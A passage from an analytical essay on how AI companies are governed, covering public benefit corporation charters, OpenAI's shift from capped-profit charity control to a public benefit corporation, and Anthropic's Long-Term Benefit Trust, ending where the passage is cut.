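Directors turning down the contract under an ordinary charter would write in the minutes that it might drive away customers and engineers. Under a PBC charter, they could write that shareholders will probably lose the whole sum and that keeping people out of prison is worth the loss. The decision is the same, but the PBC's minutes are much better evidence of a conscience because the directors had no legal reason to present the decision as good for business.

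A different board could accept the contract under either charter. The PBC's directors would have to consider the protesters first, but they could conclude that the revenue matters more, or that it will pay for research that benefits humanity. The PBC form gives directors more reasons they may cite for refusing a contract, while leaving them almost as free to accept it.

### How listed PBCs have used the form

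Laureate Education, which runs for-profit universities, became the first listed PBC in February 2017. Dammann counted nineteen companies that had been listed as PBCs by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses. Some of the best known chose benefits close to what they already sell. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies and converted in 2021, promises to make the industries it serves more productive. Warby Parker, which sells glasses and listed its shares the same year, promises to promote eye health. Pursuing such benefits may do real good, but directors seldom have to choose between them and profit.

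The stated purpose of Lemonade, an insurer that went public in 2020, is to use technology and social impact to become "the world's most loved insurance company". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask whose love it wants. Lemonade gives leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose, and in 2019 it gave $631,000, or about 1 per cent of its revenue. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon compare this with the donations of large American companies, which are about 1 per cent of pre-tax profit. The comparison is a little unfair to Lemonade, since 1 per cent of revenue is usually much more money than 1 per cent of profit, and Lemonade had no profit. But the donations also help it attract customers, so some of the money may count as marketing.

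Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read the charters of thirteen economically significant PBCs, including all three that were then listed, and found only one measurable purpose. MPower, a lender, had committed to lending to students from low-income backgrounds. The other purposes were more like that of Vital Farms, an egg producer whose aims include bringing joy to its customers. The sample is small, and the two professors do not claim that it represents PBCs in general, but it covers companies with large investors, which makes it relevant to AI.

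A broad purpose also makes a company's conduct hard to judge. Kickstarter, a website that raises money for creative projects, gives 5 per cent of its profits to the arts and to fighting inequality. It also opposed its employees' attempt to form a union, which succeeded by 46 votes to 37. Nothing in the charter would settle whether the directors had balanced everyone's interests or ignored those of the staff who wanted a union.

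In his own study, Dammann examined whether listed PBCs use their charters to make their commitments harder to escape. He matched seventeen of the nineteen PBCs with twenty ordinary Delaware companies each, 340 in all, that were similar in size and had been listed for the same number of years. He lacked financial data for the other two but included them whenever he looked at PBCs alone.

- Four of the nineteen require more than a simple majority to drop PBC status or change the public benefit. Of the other fifteen, thirteen use such a requirement to protect some other part of the charter.
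- Nine have shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep founders in control.
- None makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit.
- Twelve have a certificate from B Lab, either directly or through a subsidiary.

Dammann is fairly encouraged, because sixteen of the nineteen have at least one of three features: the higher voting threshold, unequal votes or the certificate. He thinks the companies are still experimenting, and he found stronger charters where the law firm had more experience with PBCs. Sixteen looks generous. Founders of ordinary technology companies also like unequal voting rights, which protect the mission only as long as the founder believes in it. A B Lab certificate describes past behaviour and doesn't bind anyone in future. Only four of the nineteen have the higher voting threshold, and they are the clearest cases of a board making the mission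 itself hard to remove.

These findings concern what companies promise more than what they do. Dammann's closest evidence on conduct is a comparison of ratings for environmental and social performance, in which listed PBCs were practically indistinguishable from ordinary companies. The comparison offers no evidence that the form makes a difference, and only weak evidence that it doesn't, because many scholars distrust such ratings.

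### Two companies that gave it up

Allbirds, a shoe company, went public as a PBC committed to environmental conservation and was once worth more than $4 billion. In 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million and announced it would rent out computing power for AI instead. It also asked shareholders to remove the environmental benefit from its charter (Fortune, 2026). The company explained that the new business would focus less on conservation, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*.

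Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) records that shareholders approved the amendment in June by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038. The company then dropped its PBC designation and renamed itself Smartbird, Asianet Newsable reported. The shoe business had failed and the board itself proposed the change, so this was not simply a case of greedy investors overruling a conscientious board. But data centres use a great deal of electricity, and an environmental duty might have been more useful than before as the company moved into them, yet the people who would have wanted to keep that duty had almost no votes.

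xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped its status with much less publicity. It formed in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law would require an outside assessment of its impact and a published report every year. On paper this is stricter than Delaware's private report every two years. In practice few companies seem to comply. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite a researcher who looked at 697 Nevada benefit corporations and found the required report on the website of just one.

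According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on a CNBC report, xAI gave up its public benefit status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, and the news came out only the following year. Nobody seems to have forced the change. The same founder who had adopted the public duty dropped it, and for about a year outsiders could easily have believed that the company still had it.

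### Permission without compulsion

Critics accuse companies of using the form for "impact washing", claiming a social purpose to improve their reputation while pursuing profit as usual. Dorff and colleagues report the same charge under the name "green wash". The form is open to this abuse because insincere companies can easily adopt it. Outsiders could treat PBC status as a sign of sincerity only if it were hard for an insincere company to obtain, but such a company can become a Delaware PBC by adding a few lines to its charter. It can then write a vague purpose, assess itself, keep the assessment private and give up PBC status by majority vote.

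The charge can hold even if the founders are sincere, since they may still go on to hire managers, list the shares and award stock options. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon saw no noticeable difference between the incentive pay at the three PBCs listed in 2020 and the pay at other companies. Lemonade, for instance, set aside 3.75 million shares for awards soon after it went public. These companies therefore have the incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita found in ordinary boardrooms.

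Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book in favour of the form, accepts part of the criticism, calling the statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is less optimistic, because on this view the statutes at best help companies that already want to behave well.

A more specific purpose would help a little. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon want PBCs to name one main purpose, say which goals come first when they conflict, and use terms that outsiders can measure. "Ensuring that AI benefits humanity" meets none of these conditions, because a board could cite it to justify either releasing a model or withholding it. Larkfield's charter could instead forbid the release of any model that outside testers can still use to break into a hospital network. Shareholders and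 staff would know when the company had broken that promise. But the rule would soon go out of date as models acquired dangerous abilities that its drafters had not imagined, and the board would need to keep amending the text that was supposed to bind it.

### Takeovers and impatient investors

A better reply from supporters is that permission matters most when investors are pushing hardest. Section 365 makes no exception for a sale, so a PBC's directors can argue that they may accept a lower bid from a buyer who will protect the mission, whereas an ordinary board would have to seek the best price under *Revlon*. PBC directors also have a better defence for resisting a takeover. If Craigslist had been a PBC with public service as its stated benefit, Newmark and Buckmaster's poison pill would have protected a purpose they were legally required to weigh.

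Supporters often have in mind Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which had promised 7.5 per cent of its pre-tax profit to charity. Unilever bought it in 2000, and both founders later blamed the sale on the directors' duty to shareholders. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon note that others dispute that the law left the board no choice. But if the directors merely believed they had no choice, a PBC charter would have made clear that they had one.

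But the board's power to protect the mission depends on shareholders. Suppose investors value Larkfield at $8 billion as a PBC, because they expect it to keep refusing contracts like the ministry's, and would value it at $10 billion if it took them. A buyer offers $9 billion. Shareholders gain $1 billion by selling, and the buyer gains another $1 billion by converting Larkfield into an ordinary company. The more profit a PBC gives up for its mission, the larger the premium a buyer can offer. Dammann points out that a PBC which gives up substantial profits becomes an obvious takeover target for this reason. The directors may refuse to deal, but shareholders who want the money can replace them at the next elections, or over two years if their terms are staggered.

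Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows how quickly investors can put pressure on a company even without a takeover bid. It went public in 2015 with a B Lab certificate and had hoped to become a PBC. After it reported a quarterly loss of $2.5 million in 2016, an activist investor bought in, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut 8 per cent of its staff and gave up the certificate. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon treat this as evidence that market forces can easily overwhelm the PBC form. But Etsy never adopted that form, so its directors never had the permission it gives to weigh other interests against profit. The case shows the pressure a PBC board would face, but not how long a determined board could resist it.

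Fisch and Davidoff Solomon suggest that courts could review a PBC's decision to convert back to an ordinary corporation the way they review a sale of control. Since the company's best interests include its stated purpose, the board would have to justify giving it up. That would help directors who want to keep the mission, but would do little to stop shareholders from electing directors who don't. OpenAI and Anthropic, both PBCs, have each tried to address this problem by giving someone other than investors the power to choose most or all of the board.

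## The case for charity control and capped profit: OpenAI

The most direct way to stop investors from voting out a board is to let a charity appoint it. Nobody can buy the charity, because it has no shares, and its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose.

Suppose a charity appointed Larkfield's board. The board could turn down the foreign ministry's $90 million contract without fearing the next shareholder vote. The buyer offering $9 billion would have to persuade the charity's directors, who would receive none of the money, though the charity itself might receive a lot of it. The directors could sincerely decide that spending billions of dollars on hospitals would do more good than controlling one AI company, and sell. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2024.

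A profit cap limits each investor's total return and sends any further profit to the controlling charity. OpenAI hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The owner of such a system might collect much of the income that now goes to workers. Supporters of a cap accept that investors should earn a high return for their risk, but they think a windfall on that scale should go to the public, which also bears the dangers of the technology.

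The cap does little until investors reach it. An investor who has made five times their money, with a cap of 100 times, wants more profit just as much as any other shareholder does. Until investors reach the cap, only the charity's control protects the mission.

### A charity with no investors

OpenAI (2015) began as a nonprofit research company whose goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and that when it did, a leading laboratory should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, now the chief executive, had already told Elon Musk by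 email that a company like Google should not be the one to develop powerful AI. Altman and Musk became the charity's co-chairs.

OpenAI's founding legal document, its certificate of incorporation, put the idea in stricter terms. Latsonas quotes its statement that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate also irrevocably dedicated the charity's property to the charity's purpose and barred any of the charity's income or assets from going to a director or other private person.

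A charity under such a ban can still pay salaries and own a business, but its directors may not give its property away to private people. Investors must pay a fair price for anything they receive that belongs to the charity, which is why so much of the later argument about OpenAI's structure concerned valuation.

Altman still defended the nonprofit form in 2017, saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". By then the form's weakness was fundraising. The original backers had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) reports raising $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

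### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI's leaders first believed that progress depended mainly on the ideas of top researchers. They later came to think that the best systems would keep needing more computing power, and they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash donations OpenAI had received.

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The charity ran the business as the general partner, and investors and employees put in money or work as limited partners in return for a share of the profit. OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

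The new company's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI put this in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI took to include every decision about paying investors. Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest in public benefit corporations are much looser.

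OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise, even if investors then received nothing.

OpenAI also reworded its mission, which was now to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", mainly by trying to build safe AGI itself and sharing the benefits. OpenAI says that the words changed to serve the same goal. The beneficiary is the same, but the new wording dropped the freedom from any need for financial return, which OpenAI could not keep once it had investors to repay. The task also became larger. A modest laboratory can advance a field in a good direction, but a company that sets out to ensure an outcome for all of humanity has a reason to raise as much money as it can. The Charter slightly weakens that reason, because it counts the mission as fulfilled if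 OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve it.

The need for capital soon changed the company's plans. In 2019 OpenAI said it would focus "exclusively" on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, according to its own history, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. The change may still have served the mission. OpenAI says that selling products taught it things about safety that it could not learn in the laboratory, and most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. But OpenAI made the change while the charity had full control and every investor's returns were capped, so neither arrangement had removed the pressure to earn revenue.

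### How much could investors take?

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. As TechCrunch noted at the time, the cap would not affect someone who put in $10 million until the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $500 million. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so those investors could together take more than $10 billion before the charity received anything from their share.

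Microsoft, which was not part of the first round, invested $1 billion in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI expected these to be lower, which makes sense because people who invest after a technology has begun to work take less risk and need a smaller return. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what outsiders have learned about the caps. OpenAI negotiated each one separately with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was by then in "single digits", apparently for new investments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that OpenAI was never transparent about the size of the caps.

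In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI has not acknowledged the change, according to the same post, but it would have been a large one. Take an investor with a cap of 8 times in 2025:

| Year | Cap, growing 20 per cent a year | Most that $10 million could return |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 times | $80 million |
| 2030 | about 20 times | about $200 million |
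| 2035 | about 50 times | about $500 million |
| 2040 | about 123 times | about $1.2 billion |

Within fifteen years this investor's cap would be higher than that of the first backers. An investment that starts below such a cap and gains less than 20 per cent a year will never reach it. If the reports were right, the caps now limited how fast investors' profits could grow but no longer set a fixed maximum.

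### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed to turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would run the whole business, and the charity would give up control in return for shares valued by independent advisers. The charity would then hire staff to pursue projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

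The board's main reason was money. It said that investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at the scale now required, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let directors directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. This is a strange complaint, because the structure's designers had deliberately put the mission ahead of investors. The board added that it had learned to see the mission as a "continuous objective" rather than the building of any single system. Such an objective has no end point, whereas the 2019 announcement referred to a time when the mission would be complete.

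Fortune (2024) expected the plan to change both the limits on investors' returns and the terms that kept investors from gaining financially from AGI itself. Under those terms, OpenAI's licences to other companies did not cover AGI. Brockman, one of the founders, had told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI would license technology short of AGI to pay for its research, but would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission.

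*OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the pivot. He worried that a rich charity alongside the company would give it too much leeway to become a normal company. A grant to a medical charity does not make a model safer, and Brundage wanted the mission to govern decisions about the products themselves, including their price and safety measures.

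A group that included former employees made the same point in legal terms in an open letter called "Not For Private Gain", after the words in the certificate. They argued that the plan was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. They considered control over how OpenAI develops AGI the charity's most important asset, which no grant budget could replace. This is a good argument if the main danger lies in how a few companies build AI, but it is weaker if OpenAI would build much the same systems whoever controlled it, since the charity might then do more good with the money.

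### The reversal and the terms of October 2025

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the charity would keep control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its profit caps.

Critics were only partly satisfied. OpenAI had promised that the charity alone would appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any change of mission or sale of the company. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the mission would still play "a much weaker role", because the company would no longer have an enforceable duty to put it above everything else. The article also argued that the public should keep its rights to AGI.

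OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The charity | Not the charity | The Foundation, which appoints the board |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance mission, shareholders and others | The same balance, but mission first on safety and security |
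| Investors' return | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| What the charity receives | Everything above the caps | Shares | 26 per cent of the shares, and rights to more |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, also gave up what The Decoder describes as a reported claim to about 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits. That claim had complicated the negotiations.

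These percentages have since changed. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reports in *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年* that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the company issued new shares for all of that money and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to roughly 22 per cent, worth about $190 billion. The Foundation kept its control because its power to appoint directors comes from special rights that only it holds, not from the size of its stake.

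The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's managers think the model is safe. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. If Larkfield had such a committee, it could have held back the model that helped amateurs break into hospital networks. It is much less clear that the committee could have blocked the ministry's contract, because the software would have worked as intended and the harm would have come from the customer. Outside safety and security, the directors only have to balance the mission against other interests.

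At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance", and promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. The overlap makes disagreements between the two boards less likely, but it also means that most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with a strong record in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

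### What the charity gave up in money

The charity exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for a fixed share of the whole. Which is worth more depends on how much money there is to divide and how much the investors could have taken first. Outsiders do not know how much the investors could have taken, so we will assume for illustration that the caps totaled $1 trillion.

Call the total amount available to investors, employees and the charity *V*, in trillions of dollars. Under the caps the charity would receive nothing until *V* passed 1, and then *V* − 1. With a 26 per cent stake it receives 0.26*V*, leaving aside its rights to extra shares. The two are equal when

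*V* − 1 = 0.26*V*, so *V* = 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

| Total to divide | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity would get more from its stake if OpenAI became one of the most successful companies in history but fell short of the scale its founders had in mind. It would get far more under the profit caps if OpenAI reached that scale. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

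A fair price for the exchange therefore depends on the chance of extraordinary success. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of $0.5 trillion to divide and a 10 per cent chance of $10 trillion. The charity would then receive an average of $900 billion under the caps and $377 billion with its stake. It would have needed about 62 per cent of the company to break even. If the chance of $10 trillion were only 2 per cent, it would have needed about 26 per cent.

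The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he argued that a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was giving up a claim that would be worth trillions if AGI went well.

The reported growth of the caps would improve the deal for the charity. If the full $1 trillion assumed for the caps had grown by 20 per cent a year from 2025, with nothing paid out before 2035, investors could have taken about $6.2 trillion by then. The charity would have done better under the caps only if there were more than $8.4 trillion to divide. Judging the deal properly requires the actual caps and their actual growth rate, neither of which OpenAI has published.

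### The extra share rights

OpenAI responds to such calculations by pointing out that the Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, in 2040, the Foundation receives "significant additional equity", and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to become the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

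The warrant restores some of what the charity would have received under the caps, since it pays only if the company does extremely well. But OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the recapitalisation, so ignoring any new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion before the warrant paid anything. With the assumed $1 trillion of caps, the charity would have been better off under the old terms at any value above $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, the warrant would have to pay another $6.4 trillion, nearly two thirds of the company's value, to make up the difference. OpenAI has not published the formula, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the warrant would pay.

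The Foundation's extra shares also depend on the share price on the date the warrant expires. If OpenAI's shares rose twentyfold by 2035 and then lost most of their value before 2040, investors who sold at the peak would keep their gains, but the warrant would be worth nothing.

### Was it a good exchange?

OpenAI's best argument is that the total to be divided was not fixed. Altman told employees that serving everyone who wanted to use AI would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. If investors would not supply that money under a cap, the charity could have ended up with the whole surplus of a much smaller company. On the assumed figures, a capped OpenAI with $1.2 trillion to divide would give the charity $200 billion, while an uncapped one with $3 trillion would give it $780 billion.

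Some evidence suggests that investors did insist on the restructuring. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made $22.5 billion conditional on it. But SoftBank had also said that if the restructuring failed, it would cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion, so OpenAI could have kept the old structure and still received two-thirds of the money. Other investors may have been less flexible, and a company competing at the frontier may not be able to do without the other third. Still, the charity gave up a claim that might have been worth trillions of dollars, and the public evidence that it had to is limited.

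Altman also argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one organisation might dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition should hold down profits and make a windfall less likely. But if a windfall was so unlikely, investors would have lost little under high caps and had little reason to demand their removal. The argument is stronger for the later investors, whose single-digit caps could have started to limit their returns after fairly ordinary success. But OpenAI could have raised those caps and kept an overall limit for the extreme case it was meant to cover.

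In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stresses timing instead. The Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its first payment, and a charity that wants to prepare the world for advanced AI needs the money beforehand. This is a real advantage, because a dollar spent protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks does more good before the attacks than after.

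Critics answer that the exchange also changed the charity's incentives. *Our structure* presents it as a benefit that the Foundation now holds the same kind of shares as everyone else. But the Foundation is supposed to overrule the other shareholders when the mission requires it, and whenever it does, it now loses money alongside them. If a cautious decision cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, based on its holding at the end of 2025. That is more than 300 times what it gave away that year.

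The old arrangement also had a problem, which critics tend to overlook. A charity that receives nothing until profits are extraordinary has a financial reason to gamble on extraordinary profits. Directors cannot keep the money under either arrangement, so they are tempted only to earn more for a good cause. They may give in to that temptation more easily than to the temptation of personal gain, even though it is milder.

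Latsonas compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everybody for years about the harm of eating meat, then orders a steak and explains that a few other changes will do as much good. People can change their minds honestly, but the founders had said they needed freedom from shareholders to build AI safely. They had feared that the need for money would pull them off course, and they later gave that same need as their reason for changing their minds.

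### The Foundation's money

The recapitalisation made OpenAI's charity the richest in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the charity's latest tax filing. The charity started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

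The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, to more than 200 organisations. That is roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held, but it had owned its shares in OpenAI for only two months and could not easily sell stock in a private company. Later figures are a better guide. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, reports that over the previous eight months the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of it. The approved grants equal about 0.6 per cent of what the Foundation owned at the end of 2025. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation.

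In October 2025 Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to technical work on what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce AI's risks and protect people and institutions from them. The announcement gave no deadline for spending the money. The Foundation has since added a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy. The disease research may save many lives, but it has little to do with how OpenAI builds its models. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the open letter, made a similar criticism of the 2024 plan, under which the charity's projects would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. The final terms are better in this respect, mainly because the Foundation kept its committee and its power over the board.

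### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. OpenAI has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). It is now trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after failing to find enough buyers for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had secured about $11 billion by early December.

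Investors who pay that price are betting that there will be well over $1.25 trillion to divide, since otherwise they would earn nothing for their risk. If the caps really did total about $1 trillion and these investors are right, the charity would have done better by keeping the caps.

A listing would give the Foundation a market in which to sell shares to fund its grants. It would also bring in shareholders who follow the price from day to day. These shareholders could not replace the directors as long as the Foundation keeps its special rights. But whenever the directors chose caution over profit, they could see the cost in the share price, and a lower price would leave the Foundation with less money for grants.

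## The case for independent trustees: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it loses money whenever it makes the company give up profit for safety. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic gave the equivalent role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects most of the directors and whose trustees own no part of the company.

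### Why a public benefit charter was not enough

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it made much the same point as Bebchuk and Tallarita, that directors answer to the shareholders who elect them. It did not think becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough, because the public still can't dismiss a director who ignores its interests.

Anthropic's second premise was about externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but a hospital patient can't bargain with a developer over a model that it sells to someone else. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves such people worse as externalities grow, that the externalities of AI might be larger than any before, and that the law had not yet adapted to them. Bebchuk and Tallarita would accept much of this and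 conclude that legislators should act quickly, while Anthropic concluded that until then someone other than shareholders should choose most of its directors.

Anthropic did not think that profit and the public interest usually conflict. It said that safety research requires advanced models and that building them requires revenue, so it expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they might make sure that managers tested a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. In practice, everyday business and extreme events are hard to separate, because a company can become less cautious through many ordinary decisions about launch dates, none of which looks extreme enough to involve a trustee.

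The Trust also replaces only part of what shareholders do. It does change directors' incentives, because a director who wants to keep the job has to satisfy trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price. But shareholders keep the right to sue, and the rules that bar trustees from having a financial interest do not necessarily cover the directors they choose.

### How the Trust works

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has no beneficiaries, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts do have them. If a parent leaves money in trust for a child, for example, the child can sue a trustee who misuses it. The trustees of Anthropic's Trust must instead serve a purpose that matches the company's own, which is to combine profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.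 The three lawyers helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

Someone still has to be able to sue a trustee who fails in their duties. The trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough, though the trustees may have to overrule both.

The trustees get their power from a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have chosen new ones since. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Before appointing a trustee, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei,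 as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The committee cannot veto an appointment, but the notice gives Amodei a chance to object before the trustees vote.

Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the company's stock market filing, cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can ask for information and resources, but the company may refuse to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The charter also requires the company to warn them before certain steps, which according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

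The Trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports, but only indirectly. The trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, and a launch planned for next week might go ahead first. A dangerous launch might not even reach the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the directors on such a decision. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release itself.

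### Empty seats

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power. In 2021, the company's investment documents had provided for an earlier version, which was not due to elect its first director until 2023. Under the 2023 design, the Trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company wanted time to correct an untested structure, and it thought a young firm works best with few people to consult.

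The Trust filled its board seats slowly. Its first director, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. The Trust has had the right to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026, but by loops's count it first had all four filled in April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October.

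With that seat empty, the Trust had appointed three of the directors and shareholders had elected the other three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If loops is right to infer that the Trust chose Liddell, then the Trust's appointees had outnumbered the other directors for little more than a month since 2023. The vacancy matters only when the directors disagree, but the Trust exists for those disagreements.

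The trustees themselves have changed often. Only the chair remains from the first five. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson had finished their terms by January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by late October, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the following four:

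- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in mid-2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October

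Two of the four trustees had served for less than six months when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and the fifth position was vacant. All four are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, the first field Anthropic lists when describing the trustees' expertise. Anthropic said Bernanke would help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees.

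### The suspicion that the Trust was powerless

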